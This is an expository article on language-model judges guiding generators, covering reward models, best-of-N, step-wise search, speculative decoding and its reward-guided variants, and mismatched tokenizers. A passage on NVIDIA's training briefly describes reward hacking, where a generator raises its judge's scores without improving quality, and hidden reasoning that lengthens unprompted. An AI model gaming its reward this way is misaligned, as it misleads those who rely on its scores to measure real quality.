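# Guiding one language model with another model's judgment

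## How one model guides another, and the ways the two can differ

A language model picks its words partly by chance, so the same question can get a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Developers use this variation by having a second model score what the first one writes. They may keep the answer with the best score, use the scores to steer the first model as it writes, or train it to write more of what scores well. The first model is the generator and the second is the judge. Research papers also call the generator a policy, solver or student, and the judge a verifier, evaluator or critic.

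The judge and the model it guides often come from different companies. In *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model got 49.8% right when it wrote one solution per problem, and 66.4% when the researchers sampled many solutions and took the most common answer. With a judge scoring the work and the best search strategy they found, it reached 80.6%. Search kept improving with more computation when the judge came from Qwen2.5-Math, a series from Alibaba, or from Skywork, whose judges were built on Qwen2.5-Math models. Search did poorly with the other three judges, sometimes worse than the majority vote, even though two of them were built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model whose solutions they were scoring.

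A shared origin therefore does not guarantee better results. The comparison also does not prove that a judge of different origin is better, since the judges that gave better results also tended to be better at spotting faulty steps. Other studies differ on whether a judge unlike the generator helps. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, found that judges from another model family select correct answers better than judges from the generator's own. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a generator can perform worse after training when its judge has a different training history. These findings can both be true, because a judge needs different abilities to select an answer than to train a model, and because "a different model" can mean several things.

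### Tokens and probabilities

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, and its vocabulary is the full set of tokens it can use. One tokenizer may keep "unbelievable" whole while another cuts it into "un", "believ" and "able".

At each position the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary and converts these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. A program draws one token from that distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024) gives the probability of a whole output y given a prompt x as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it. An output of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. A solution several hundred tokens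 long usually has a tiny probability, and there are far too many possible solutions to list, so guidance has to work on samples.

### Where a judge can act

The simplest time to use the judge is after the generator has finished writing. In best-of-N, the generator writes N complete outputs, the judge scores each, and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues had one generator write 16 answers to each prompt and then had 113 judges rank the same answers, which isolates the judge's contribution. In rejection sampling, a similar method, the generator keeps writing outputs until the judge accepts one. Both methods need only the generator's text.

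A judge can also score unfinished solutions after each step. Beam search, as Liu and colleagues ran it, might begin with 16 candidate first steps. The judge scores them and the program keeps the best four. The generator then writes four continuations of each, which makes 16 again, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A judge's mistake does more harm here than in best-of-N, because if it gives a good first step a low score, the search loses every solution that would have followed from that step.

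The judge can act on even single tokens. In guided decoding, its scores raise or lower the probability of each candidate token before the program samples one. Some authors also use the term for step-by-step search. Welleck and colleagues distinguish methods that need the generator's next-token probabilities from those that treat the generator as a black box. In guided decoding, the judge must also score text that breaks off mid-sentence, which it may not have been trained to do.

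Finally, one model can guide another during training. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA's report on its model of that name, describes a full-scale example. NVIDIA took Qwen3-235B, an Alibaba model far larger than its own, and trained it to compare two answers to the same prompt. The generator then wrote 16 answers to each prompt. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 judgments per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the answers in a ring and compared each with the next, which takes 16. It ran every comparison in both orders because such judges can favour an answer for its position. Each answer's average score became its reward, and reinforcement learning adjusted the generator's weights to make high-reward answers more likely.

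The judge in that case read only the final answers, yet the generator's hidden reasoning kept getting longer during training, and NVIDIA had to add a separate reward for brevity. Selection has no such side effects because it doesn't change the generator. Training changes what the generator writes next, and therefore what the judge has to score. This can also lead to reward hacking, where the generator's scores rise but the quality of its output doesn't.

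### Kinds of judge

A reward model returns one number for the quality of an output. Its developers usually take an existing language model and, as Wu (2025), in *Sailing by the Stars*, describes, fit it with an output layer that produces a score. They then train it on pairs of answers in which people or an automatic check have marked one as better. The usual training rule, the Bradley-Terry model, turns two scores into a probability that the first answer is the better one:

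P(first is better) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% probability of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% probability. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so a 7 from one reward model can't be compared with a 7 from another, even if both models rank answers perfectly.

Process reward models score the individual steps of a solution, whether or not it is finished. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) likens this to partial credit. Developers train these models on step labels from human annotators or an algorithm. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) traces their use from re-ranking finished answers to guiding search and supplying rewards in training. To rank whole solutions, developers can use the lowest, last or average step score, then either keep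 the top solution or add up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. The choice matters for some models. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons on MATH-500, Skywork-PRM-7B gave 83.0% accuracy when they kept the solution whose lowest step score was highest, and 87.0% when they added up the last-step scores for each answer. The first method did worse than a plain majority vote, which gave 86.8%.

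A generative judge, such as NVIDIA's, writes an assessment and then gives a verdict or a score. This lets it work through the problem before judging. A general-purpose chat model can serve as a generative judge with only a prompt.

Finally, another model's token probabilities can serve as the score. Any language model can provide these without being trained to judge, as long as it can split the text into its own tokens. Speculative decoding uses them when a large model checks tokens proposed by a small one. It is designed to sample from the large model's own distribution, whereas most other forms of guidance seek a compromise between the generator and the judge.

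### What guidance aims at

That compromise has a standard form:

p*(y|x) ∝ p(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / b)

Here x is the prompt and y is a possible output. The generator by itself writes y with probability p(y|x), the judge gives y the score r(x, y), and p* is the distribution after guidance. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so after multiplying, one divides by the total to make the probabilities add up to 1. The larger the positive number b is, the closer p* stays to the generator's original distribution; when b is small, the judge's scores dominate.

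Suppose the generator can produce only three outputs, A, B and C, with the probabilities and scores below. With b = 1, the multipliers exp(r/b) are 1, 2.72 and 7.39. Multiplying each probability by its multiplier gives 0.60, 0.82 and 0.74. Dividing these products by their sum, 2.15, gives the fifth column.

| Output | Generator alone | Judge's score | b = 2 | b = 1 | b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
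| A | 0.60 | 0 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.30 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

*The Missing Piece in Pre-trained Model Evaluation* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula as the exact solution to maximising the average score minus a penalty for drifting away from the generator. The penalty is b times the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. It is the average, over outputs drawn from the new distribution, of the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old. (The paper writes β for 1/b.) With b = 1, leaving the generator unchanged gives an average score of 0.5 and no penalty. Always choosing C gives an average score of 2 but a penalty of 2.30, for a net of −0.30. The distribution in the table gives an average score of 1.06 and a penalty of 0.30, for a net of 0.77, which is the highest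 possible.

Adding a constant to every score doesn't change the formula's result, but stretching the scores does. A judge whose scores are twice as far apart has exactly the same effect as the old judge with b cut in half. Swapping judges without rescaling the scores therefore changes the strength of the guidance as well as its direction. Wang and colleagues avoid this problem by standardising scores for each prompt. The formula also raises the probability of answers the judge wrongly favours. If C is a wrong answer that the judge scores highly for its attractive layout, its probability still rises from 0.10 to 0.34.

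Best-of-N only approximates this target, with a larger N acting like a smaller b. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty would ideally end at the target. The penalty weight corresponds to b, and was 0.05 in Malik and colleagues' training runs. Wang and colleagues sample from the target without training. They start from the best of four responses, cut it at a random point and let the generator rewrite the rest. They keep the new version if it scores higher, and otherwise keep it with a probability that shrinks as the drop in score grows. Guided this way by an outside reward model, Qwen3-8B-Base, which has not been trained to follow instructions, rose from 8.8 to 44.5 on AlpacaEval 2.0, which tests that skill.

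### Counting a judge's errors

When each answer is either right or wrong and the judge either accepts or rejects it, two rates describe the judge's errors. The true positive rate is the share of correct outputs the judge accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect outputs it rejects. Neither rate measures how much the judge will help, so Lu and colleagues define verifier gain as the accuracy among the outputs the judge accepts minus the generator's accuracy without the judge.

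If a generator is right half the time, 50 of every 100 answers are correct, and a judge that accepts 90% of correct answers accepts 45 of them. If the judge also accepts 30% of the wrong answers, that adds 15, so 45 of the 60 accepted answers are correct and accuracy rises from 50% to 75%. A second judge that accepts the same 45 correct answers but 60% of the wrong ones adds 30, so 45 of 75 are correct and accuracy rises only to 60%. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from how many wrong answers each judge accepts.

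The gain also depends on the generator, even when the judge stays the same. If the generator is right 90% of the time, the stricter of those judges accepts 81 correct answers and 3 wrong ones out of every 100. The accepted answers are then 96% accurate, a gain of about 6 points.

Strictly, verifier gain describes the limit in which the generator can keep sampling until the judge accepts an answer. Lu and colleagues compared it with real rejection sampling for 144 pairs of models and found that it predicted the improvement well, and better with ten attempts allowed than with three. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same measure. It averages over problems, with 64 answers to each, and uses the generator's own accuracy when the judge rejects all of them.

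The rates also vary with the generator. In Zhou and colleagues' mathematics tests, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the generators' strength, because stronger generators make mistakes that are harder to see, and they find the same decline for nearly all of their judges. But Qwen3-32B is also related to the judge, so we cannot tell from these two rates alone whether the difference comes from the generator's strength or from leniency towards a related model.

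### Five differences

Much of the literature compares "the same model" with "a different model", but a generator and its judge can differ in at least five ways, and each can vary separately.

The two models may use different tokenizers. This hardly matters in best-of-N, where the program can give the judge plain text, but it matters a great deal when the models' token probabilities have to be combined, because the models may split the same text into different tokens. It also affects some training software. Malik and colleagues used only judges that shared the generator's tokenizer in their reinforcement learning runs, because mixing tokenizers was complicated to implement.

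The judge's training data can differ even when everything else matches. An on-policy judge is trained on outputs from the generator it guides, and an off-policy judge is trained on other outputs. The two Llama-based judges in Liu and colleagues' study started from the same model, but one was trained on solutions by a Mistral model and the other on longer solutions by a DeepSeek model. Each guided the same Llama generator as it tried to find the smallest multiple of 30 whose digits are all 0 or 2. With the Mistral-trained judge, the search ended at 660, which is wrong because it contains a 6. With the DeepSeek-trained judge, it ended at the correct answer, 2220, after using nearly three times as many tokens. Both final answers received a score of 0.81. This is one hand-picked example, but across the experiments, search with the DeepSeek-trained judge used almost twice as many tokens. *Process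 Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) treats this mismatch between generators as a source of error distinct from a judge's general lack of training.

Lineage is the chain of checkpoints a model came from, including the stages after pretraining. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Base further to produce Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the Allen Institute for AI trained the same base model to produce Tulu 3 8B SFT. The two resulting models share a tokenizer and everything learned in pretraining, but their lineages diverge after that. This divergence caused the damage in Malik and colleagues' training runs.

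Knowledge means the facts a model has available. A judge can check a completed Sudoku grid by applying the rules, however hard the puzzle was to solve. Questions of science or general knowledge usually have no such shortcut, and Lu and colleagues observe that verifying an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as producing it.

Ability is skill at solving the given problems, which Zhou and colleagues measure as the share of 64 attempts that succeed. The judge need not be more able than the generator. Liu and colleagues got strong results using a judge with 7 billion parameters to guide a generator with 72 billion.

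The word "family" overlaps with all five differences, and researchers define it differently. Zhou and colleagues put Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 in one family. Lu and colleagues treat them as two families, and they also separate a base model from its own post-trained version, arguing that the two behave very differently. By their definition, when the base version of Llama 3.1 judges the Instruct version, the two are a cross-family pair, even though they share a tokenizer and pretraining. A "cross-family" result may therefore involve models from rival companies, or a model and its own post-trained version.

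## Speculative decoding: when a mismatch costs speed and when it costs quality

A large language model writes slowly because each token takes a full run of the model, and each run has to wait for the previous token. Checking existing text is much quicker because the model can compute its next-token probabilities at several positions in a single run. In speculative decoding, a small, fast draft model writes a few tokens ahead, and the large target model checks them together. *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding* (Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, 2022) introduced the method and made T5-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter Google model, two to three times as fast without changing what it writes.

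In speculative decoding, the draft model is the generator and the target model is the judge. They never match perfectly, because the draft only saves time if it is much smaller than the target. In the original method, a mismatch only slows generation. Several newer methods use different rules for which tokens or steps to keep, so they can produce better or worse text than the target would alone.

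### The acceptance rule

In each round the draft writes a fixed number of tokens, say K. The program records the distribution q from which the draft drew each one. The target then runs once over all K tokens, which gives its own distribution p at each of those positions and at the next one. The program goes through the drafted tokens in order and keeps each token x with probability

min(1, p(x) / q(x))

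The program always accepts a drafted token if the target model gives it at least as much probability as the draft model did. If the target gives it half as much, the program accepts it half the time. At the first rejection, the program discards that token and everything after it, then draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, p(x) − q(x)), where p is the target's probability and q is the draft's. The replacement is therefore always a token to which the draft gave less probability than the target did. If the program accepts every drafted token, it draws one more from the target's distribution for the next position. A round that drafts K tokens therefore adds at least one token and at most K + 1.

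Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and the two models give them these probabilities:

| Token | Draft (q) | Target (p) | Chance of surviving | Output as a kept draft | Output as a replacement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The program keeps 70% of drafted tokens. The 30% it rejects are all A, which the draft proposes twice as often as it should. The draft gives B 0.2 less probability than the target does, and C 0.1 less, so the program replaces a rejected A with B two-thirds of the time and with C one-third of the time. This makes the last column exactly p.

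This works for any draft. The proof, which Chordiya (2026) sets out in *Lossless but Not Free*, starts from the fact that a token y can reach the output in two ways. In the first, the draft proposes y and the program keeps it. This has probability q(y) · min(1, p(y)/q(y)), which equals min(p(y), q(y)). In the second, the program rejects the draft's proposal and draws y as the replacement. The total probability of a rejection is 1 − Σ min(p, q). Because the target's probabilities add up to 1, this equals Σ max(0, p − q), which is the same number that one divides by to turn max(0, p − q) into a proper distribution. The two cancel, leaving a probability of max(0, p(y) − q(y)) for the second route. Adding the two routes gives

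min(p(y), q(y)) + max(0, p(y) − q(y)) = p(y)

If the target gives y less probability than the draft does, the first term is p(y) and the second is zero. Otherwise the first is q(y) and the second is p(y) − q(y). The sum is p(y) in both cases, so the output distribution doesn't depend on the draft's. Applying the same argument at each position in turn extends the result to the whole text.

This result depends on the replacement rule. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a widely used shortcut, drawing the replacement from p itself, is only approximate. In the example, the shortcut would output A, B and C with probabilities 0.39, 0.45 and 0.16, which shifts the output part of the way from p back towards the draft's distribution.

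With the full rule, a program can switch draft models partway through a text. *BANDITSPEC* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proved that the output distribution stays the same however the program picks a draft model for each round, and only the number of rounds changes. Chordiya tested the rule on real models, comparing about 9,200 tokens from speculative decoding with as many from the target alone, and found no difference in a statistical test.

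### What a poor draft costs

The acceptance rate, α, is the sum of min(p, q) over the vocabulary, or 0.7 in the example. If it is the same at every position, the average number of tokens per round is

(1 − α^(K+1)) / (1 − α)

With four drafted tokens and α = 0.7, that comes to about 2.8 tokens for each run of the target. If a much worse draft gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, the acceptance rate falls to 0.3 and each run yields only 1.4 tokens, but the output probabilities are still 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2.

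In an extreme case, Leviathan and colleagues drafted English-German translations with a bigram model, a lookup table that guesses each token from the one before. T5-XXL accepted only about 20% of the guesses, but because a lookup takes almost no time, decoding would still run at 1.25 times the usual speed.

Draft models take time to run. If one draft step takes c times as long as one target run, the speedup is the number of tokens per round divided by Kc + 1. In the example, a draft model with c = 0.05 makes writing 2.3 times as fast as using the target alone, while one with c = 0.5 makes it about 8% slower.

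Acceptance rates depend on the pair of models and the kind of text. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) reports rates of 0.7 to 0.9 for pairs within Meta's Llama series. *Acceptance Dynamics Across Cognitive Domains in Speculative Decoding* (2026) reports lower rates for a 1-billion-parameter draft model and a 7-billion-parameter target model, from 0.52 on mathematics to 0.57 on chat.

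Chordiya's best pair in the main tests, both Qwen2.5 models, behaved much like the worked example. The target accepted the first of four drafted tokens in 66% of rounds but the fourth in only 24%, because a token can be accepted only if all those before it are. Each round yielded about 2.7 tokens, and writing was 1.57 times as fast. But three of Chordiya's five laptop set-ups were slower than the target alone. In one, a draft step took 18.0 milliseconds and a target step only 13.6. The other two were slower because their software checked the drafted tokens one after another instead of together.

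In all these cases, a bad choice of draft wastes time and leaves the text as good as before. What secures this is the premise that the target's own distribution is the goal. The target can't misjudge a token, because the right probability for that token is by definition the one the target computes. (The two models also need the same vocabulary, so that p(x) and q(x) refer to the same token.)

The guarantee therefore applies to the target's mistakes too. *Reward-Guided Speculative Decoding for Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Liao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports a case where this lowers accuracy. On a set of Chinese middle-school exam questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter draft model answered 75.2% correctly and its 7-billion-parameter target only 72.3%. Speculative decoding scored 73.3%, close to the target's score and below the draft's.

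### Letting a reward model decide

Liao and colleagues dropped the requirement that the output follow the target model's distribution. In reward-guided speculative decoding, the draft model writes a whole reasoning step, which ends at a blank line, and a process reward model scores it between 0 and 1. If the score is at least 0.7, the method keeps the step. Otherwise the target model rewrites the step from the same starting point, and the method accepts that version without scoring it. On the middle-school questions, this method scored 78.2%, higher than either model alone.

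The resulting distribution over steps is a mixture of the two models:

P(y) = w(y) · q(y) + v · p(y)

Here w(y) is 1 if the judge's score for step y reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise, and v is the probability that the judge rejects the draft's step. Suppose A, B and C are now whole steps, with the same probabilities as before, and the judge scores them 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. It rejects only A, so v is 0.6. A can appear only when the target writes it, with probability 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. B has probability 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.60, and C has 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.22.

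If A is a mistake, the combined system makes it less often than the draft (0.6) or the target (0.3), which is how it can outperform both models. But if A is the only correct step and the judge scores it wrongly, the system is right less often than either model.

Liao and colleagues prove a weaker guarantee. If the target's average score is at least as high as the draft's, and a higher score never makes a step less likely to be accepted, then the mixture's average score is at least as high as the draft's. In the example, the draft averages 0.57, the target 0.70 and the mixture 0.75. The proof doesn't show that the mixture will match the target, and it concerns the judge's scores, not whether the steps are correct. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) draws this distinction explicitly, treating the process reward model as an approximation to a "gold reward"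 that captures quality perfectly. How well the approximation holds for a given draft has to be tested.

Liao and colleagues tested their method on six benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science. These are the average accuracies with a 7-billion-parameter judge from Skywork and a threshold of 0.7:

| Draft and target | Target alone | Speculative decoding | Reward-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5B and 7B | 65.3 | 64.6 | 66.1 |
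| Qwen2.5-Math, 7B and 72B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 72.7 |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B and 7B | 59.9 | 59.1 | 59.4 |
| Llama 3, 1B and 8B | 41.4 | 41.1 | 41.9 |

In theory, the second and third columns should differ only by chance. Liao and colleagues attribute the small shortfall to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

The gains over the target are under one point, but they come with much less computation. On MATH-500, the 7B draft and 72B target reached 88.0%, against 85.6% for the 72B model alone, while using about 4.4 times less computation. With the smaller mathematics pair, the draft finished 48% of the MATH-500 questions without using the target. That share was 84% for the easiest questions and 19% for the hardest. The judge's scores contributed to the accuracy, since keeping draft steps at random with similar computation gave the lowest accuracy of the acceptance rules tested.

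Whether the judge and generator come from the same model family doesn't explain which pairs gained. The Skywork judge is based on Qwen2.5-Math, yet it slightly helped the unrelated Llama pair and lowered the general-purpose Qwen2.5 pair's average. Much of that loss came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, where accuracy fell from 28.8% to 20.2%. A smaller Skywork judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, raised accuracy on the same questions to 31.3%. With so few questions, some of this may be chance, but it shows that a larger judge isn't always safer.

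The clearest loss came on open-ended writing. Liao and colleagues knew of no process reward model for general text, so they used one trained to score complete answers to score each passage as the draft model generated it. They also hadn't tuned the threshold much. On AlpacaEval, where another model compares the answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, the draft model won 7.1% of comparisons, the target model 24.5% and the combination 18.9%. The combination lost nearly a quarter of the target model's win rate, which the original acceptance rule would have preserved.

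### When the large model can't do better

A fixed threshold also wastes time and misses improvements. Suppose the threshold is 0.7. If a draft step scores 0.5 and the target's version would also score 0.5, the threshold sends the step to the target, which takes time and gains nothing. If the next draft step scores 0.75 and the target's version would score 0.95, the threshold keeps the draft and misses an improvement of 0.2. The draft's score alone can't separate these cases, because the gain from using the target depends on the difference between the two models' scores.

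In Liao and colleagues' derivation, the best threshold depends on the target's average score at that point in the solution, adjusted for the limit on how often the target can be called. Their experiments used a constant threshold instead. Finding the average score would require running the target, which uses the computation the method is meant to save.

Maheswaran, Tiwari and colleagues (2025) found in *ARBITRAGE* that when reward-guided decoding called the target, about 60% of the new steps scored no higher than the drafts they replaced. If it sent 70% of all steps to the target, the target rewrote about 40% of all steps without raising their scores. They give two reasons. Sometimes the judge gives a low score to a step that is essentially correct, and the target writes much the same thing again. On the hardest steps, the draft model and the target may make the same error.

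Their alternative is to call the target only when its advantage, the target's score minus the draft's, is large enough. They first consider an ideal version where both scores are known. With up to B calls to the target, the total score is the sum of all the draft scores plus the advantages of the steps sent to the target. The total is therefore highest when those are the B steps with the largest positive advantages, which amounts to setting a threshold on the advantage. The proof assumes that changing one step doesn't affect the scores of later steps, which is a strong assumption for reasoning, where each step builds on the ones before.

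The ideal version needs the target's step to decide whether to request it, so Maheswaran and colleagues trained a small model, the router, to predict from the draft's step and the preceding text whether the target's step would score higher. For training data, they took 30,000 mathematics questions, had the draft and the target each write the next step from the same point, and scored both steps with a process reward model. For one Llama pair, the target scored higher on about 38% of steps.

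The router's predictions are rough. In a typical version, it correctly classified 70% of the steps where the draft was good enough and 73% of those where the target was better. Its ranking of steps by advantage correlated only weakly with the true ranking (about 0.15, where 1 is perfect). It still beat the fixed threshold. At the same accuracy, it was up to 1.62 times as fast as reward-guided decoding on MATH-500, with a compressed copy of the target as the draft. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, it was up to 1.97 times as fast with a 1B draft and an 8B target.

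The router has no guarantee of its own, and it still depends on the reward model, whose scores supplied every training label even though it no longer scores steps while the system is running. If the reward model overrates the target's style of writing, the router will learn to send steps to the target because of that style. Maheswaran and colleagues also trained a separate router for each pair of draft and target models, so replacing either model means collecting new comparisons.

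### Learning when to keep the draft's token

The original method misses another kind of gain. When both models always take their most probable token, the method accepts the draft's token only if it matches the target's, and otherwise uses the target's. In *Beyond the Target*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied these disagreements by forcing the draft's token in one continuation and the target's in another, letting the same system finish both, and checking the final answers.

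| Outcome of the two continuations | Share of disagreements | How often CoSpec kept the draft's token |
|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 41.5% | 82% |
| Both wrong | 30.0% | 62% |
| Only the target's correct | 18.0% | 20% |
| Only the draft's correct | 10.5% | 78% |

In more than 70% of disagreements, the choice of token had no effect on whether the answer was right, so rejecting the draft model's token only slowed decoding. Always using the target model's token works better than always using the draft model's, but it gives up the 10.5% of cases where only the draft model's token led to a correct answer.

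Li and colleagues' system, CoSpec, tries to recover them. The draft model writes 25 tokens and the target model checks them in one run, as usual. Wherever their tokens differ, a third model, the arbitrator, selects one using the prompt, the text so far and both models' tokens for the whole round. If it selects the draft's token, checking continues, because the target's later predictions were already computed with that token in place. If it selects the target's, the round ends.

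Li and colleagues first trained the arbitrator on another model's scores for the competing tokens. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for accepting long stretches of draft tokens in solutions that ended correctly. When a solution failed, they penalized the arbitrator for keeping draft tokens to which the target gave very low probability. They also gave it a smaller penalty for rejecting draft tokens, since the target's choice had led to failure too.

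In the table, compared with always following the target, the arbitrator's choices correct about 8 wrong answers per 100 disagreements and make fewer than 4 right answers wrong. Averaged over one mathematics and two programming benchmarks, CoSpec raised the score of a 70B Llama target with an 8B draft from 90.05 to 91.73, at 3.96 times the speed. For a Qwen3 pair, the score rose from 83.84 to 86.46 at about twice the speed. The arbitrator had trained only on mathematics, so the gains in programming show that what it learned applies beyond mathematics.

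However, CoSpec's gains come from a small number of problems. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the Llama target solved 1,261, and the draft solved only 20 of those the target missed. CoSpec solved about 13 more problems than the target. On HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, it solved three more.

CoSpec doesn't guarantee that its output will match the target's distribution or accuracy. Its accuracy depends on the arbitrator and on how readily it keeps the draft's tokens. On GSM8K, the Llama target scored 95.6 alone. CoSpec scored 96.6 when it kept a draft token only if the arbitrator gave that choice a probability above 0.6. Lowering the cut-off to 0.4 made it slightly faster but reduced its score to 93.2. Li and colleagues also tried an arbitrator that couldn't compare the two models' tokens in both directions, and the score fell to 88.1. The draft and target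 models didn't change between these runs. Li and colleagues advise against CoSpec where an application needs samples from the target's exact distribution.

### Choosing a judge from outside the pair

A separate judge that decides whether to accept the draft model's output need not be a specialised reward model or be related to the draft or the target. *From Tokens to Steps* (Purohit, Narayanam and Pal, 2026) instead replaced the outside reward model with signals from within the draft and target, such as their confidence. *Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of judge on software agents, which read a screenshot and choose the next action. A Qwen3-VL draft with 2 billion parameters proposed four actions, and if the judge rejected them all, an 8-billion-parameter target from the same series wrote the step.

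Mao and colleagues used Jev as their judge, a commercial model that neither the draft nor the target is built on. Given the screenshot and a proposed action, Jev returns the probability that the action is right. The system keeps the highest-scoring of the four proposed actions if its probability is at least 0.5. On websites that were not used to set this threshold, the target alone chose correctly 63.3% of the time. With Jev as judge, accuracy rose to 66.8%, and the target wrote only 23% of the steps. With the target as judge, answering the same question about each action, accuracy was 65.1%. With a process reward model for images as judge, accuracy was 61.0%, worse than using no draft at all, even though the target wrote more of the steps.

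One reason for the difference is that the target's answers were almost always close to 0 or 1, so adjusting the threshold had little effect. Jev gave more intermediate answers. Jev's advantage also depended on having the screenshot the agent saw. Without it, the system did no better than the target alone.

Mao and colleagues offer a different guarantee. If a judge's probabilities are accurate, so that 80% of the actions it scores at 0.8 are right, the share of accepted actions that are wrong is at most 1 minus the acceptance threshold. A threshold of 0.5 therefore guarantees only that at least half of the accepted actions are right. The probabilities must also be accurate for the actions the system picks, and picking the highest of four scores favours actions that the judge overrates.

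Even a good judge can't help if none of the draft's proposals are right. Across 16 combinations of models and tasks, the gain over the target closely followed how often at least one of the draft's four proposals was right, compared with how often the target was right. The draft and the target did not have to be related, and they did not need a shared vocabulary because they exchanged whole steps as text. For example, pairing Qwen3-VL-2B as the draft with Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 as the target raised accuracy on a set of phone tasks from 34.1% to 45.9%.

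## Different tokenizers: what breaks and what can be repaired

A generator might split the word "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", while its judge splits it into "unh" and "appy". This difference hardly matters once the generator has finished the text being judged, because a program can join the generator's tokens into ordinary text and the judge's tokenizer can then split that text again. Best-of-N, rejection sampling and scoring whole steps all work this way.

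Some tokenizers alter text as they split it, for example by merging several spaces into one, changing capitals to lower case or replacing "é" with "e". A judge with such a tokenizer can't distinguish two answers that differ only in these details, so it could miss a spacing error in a language like Python, where spaces affect what a program does.

Token-level guidance has two problems when the models use different tokenizers. First, the token boundaries differ. If the generator splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" but the judge's first token is "unh", the judge has no position that matches the generator's after "un". Second, the vocabularies differ. Models refer to tokens by number, and the same number usually stands for different text in each model. Even after a program translates the numbers into text, "happy" may be a candidate for the generator's next token but not a token in the judge's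 vocabulary, so the judge has no probability for it.

We can still compare the models over the whole word. If the generator gives "un" a probability of 0.2 and then "happy" 0.5, its probability for the word is 0.10. If the judge gives "unh" 0.16 and then "appy" 0.75, its probability is 0.12. Both products refer to the same seven letters, even though the two splits share no tokens. Each product covers only one way of splitting the word, however, and *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) points out that a model may spread its probability over several.

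### Cutting the text again

Speculative decoding can work when the draft and target models have different vocabularies, even though its acceptance rule compares their probabilities for the same token. *Accelerating LLM Inference with Lossless Speculative Decoding Algorithms for Heterogeneous Vocabularies* (Timor, Mamou and colleagues, 2025) gives three algorithms that do this and still produce text with exactly the target's distribution.

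String-level exact match passes the draft to the target model as plain text. The draft model generates several tokens in its own vocabulary, and the program joins them into text and splits that text with the target's tokenizer. The target then runs once over the result and draws a token from its own distribution at each position. The program keeps the drafted tokens until one differs from the target's draw, then uses the target's token there and discards the rest of the draft. Every token in the output is therefore one that the target drew.

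Exact matching accepts fewer drafted tokens than the usual rule. In the earlier example with tokens A, B and C, the draft's probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the target's were 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the usual rule kept 70% of drafted tokens. Exact matching requires both models to draw the same token independently, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.35. Even a draft model identical to the target would match it only 38% of the time. The two rules accept equally many tokens when both models always take their most probable token, and Timor and colleagues used exact matching only in that setting.

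Retokenizing text can also cause false rejections. *Cross-Family Speculative Decoding for Polish Language Models on Apple Silicon* (2026) explains that tokenizers often give the same letters different token numbers depending on whether they start a text, follow a space or fall inside a word. If a program retokenizes a drafted passage without considering its context, the target model may reject tokens even though both models agree on the text. *TokenTiming* (2025) warns that the acceptance rate can collapse when retokenizing doesn't recover the original.

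Timor and colleagues found that tokenizers that alter text reduced acceptance significantly. To address this, they compare the newly cut tokens with those the program has already accepted, find the longest stretch where the two match, and add only what follows it.

Their second algorithm, string-level rejection sampling, restores the usual acceptance rule. It needs the probability that the draft's text, when retokenized with the target's tokenizer, would begin with a given target token. Many sequences of draft tokens can produce the same text, so the algorithm has to add up their probabilities. The word "hello" can be split in 16 ways, because each of the four gaps between its letters can be cut or left whole. The vocabulary of Qwen2-7B-Instruct allows 14 of them, and computing the sum takes 16 runs of the draft model. Among the 150,000 shortest tokens in that vocabulary, a token can be split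 in 144 ways on average and 65,536 at most. The algorithm may therefore be practical only for draft models with short tokens, such as those that write one byte at a time.

### Keeping only the shared tokens

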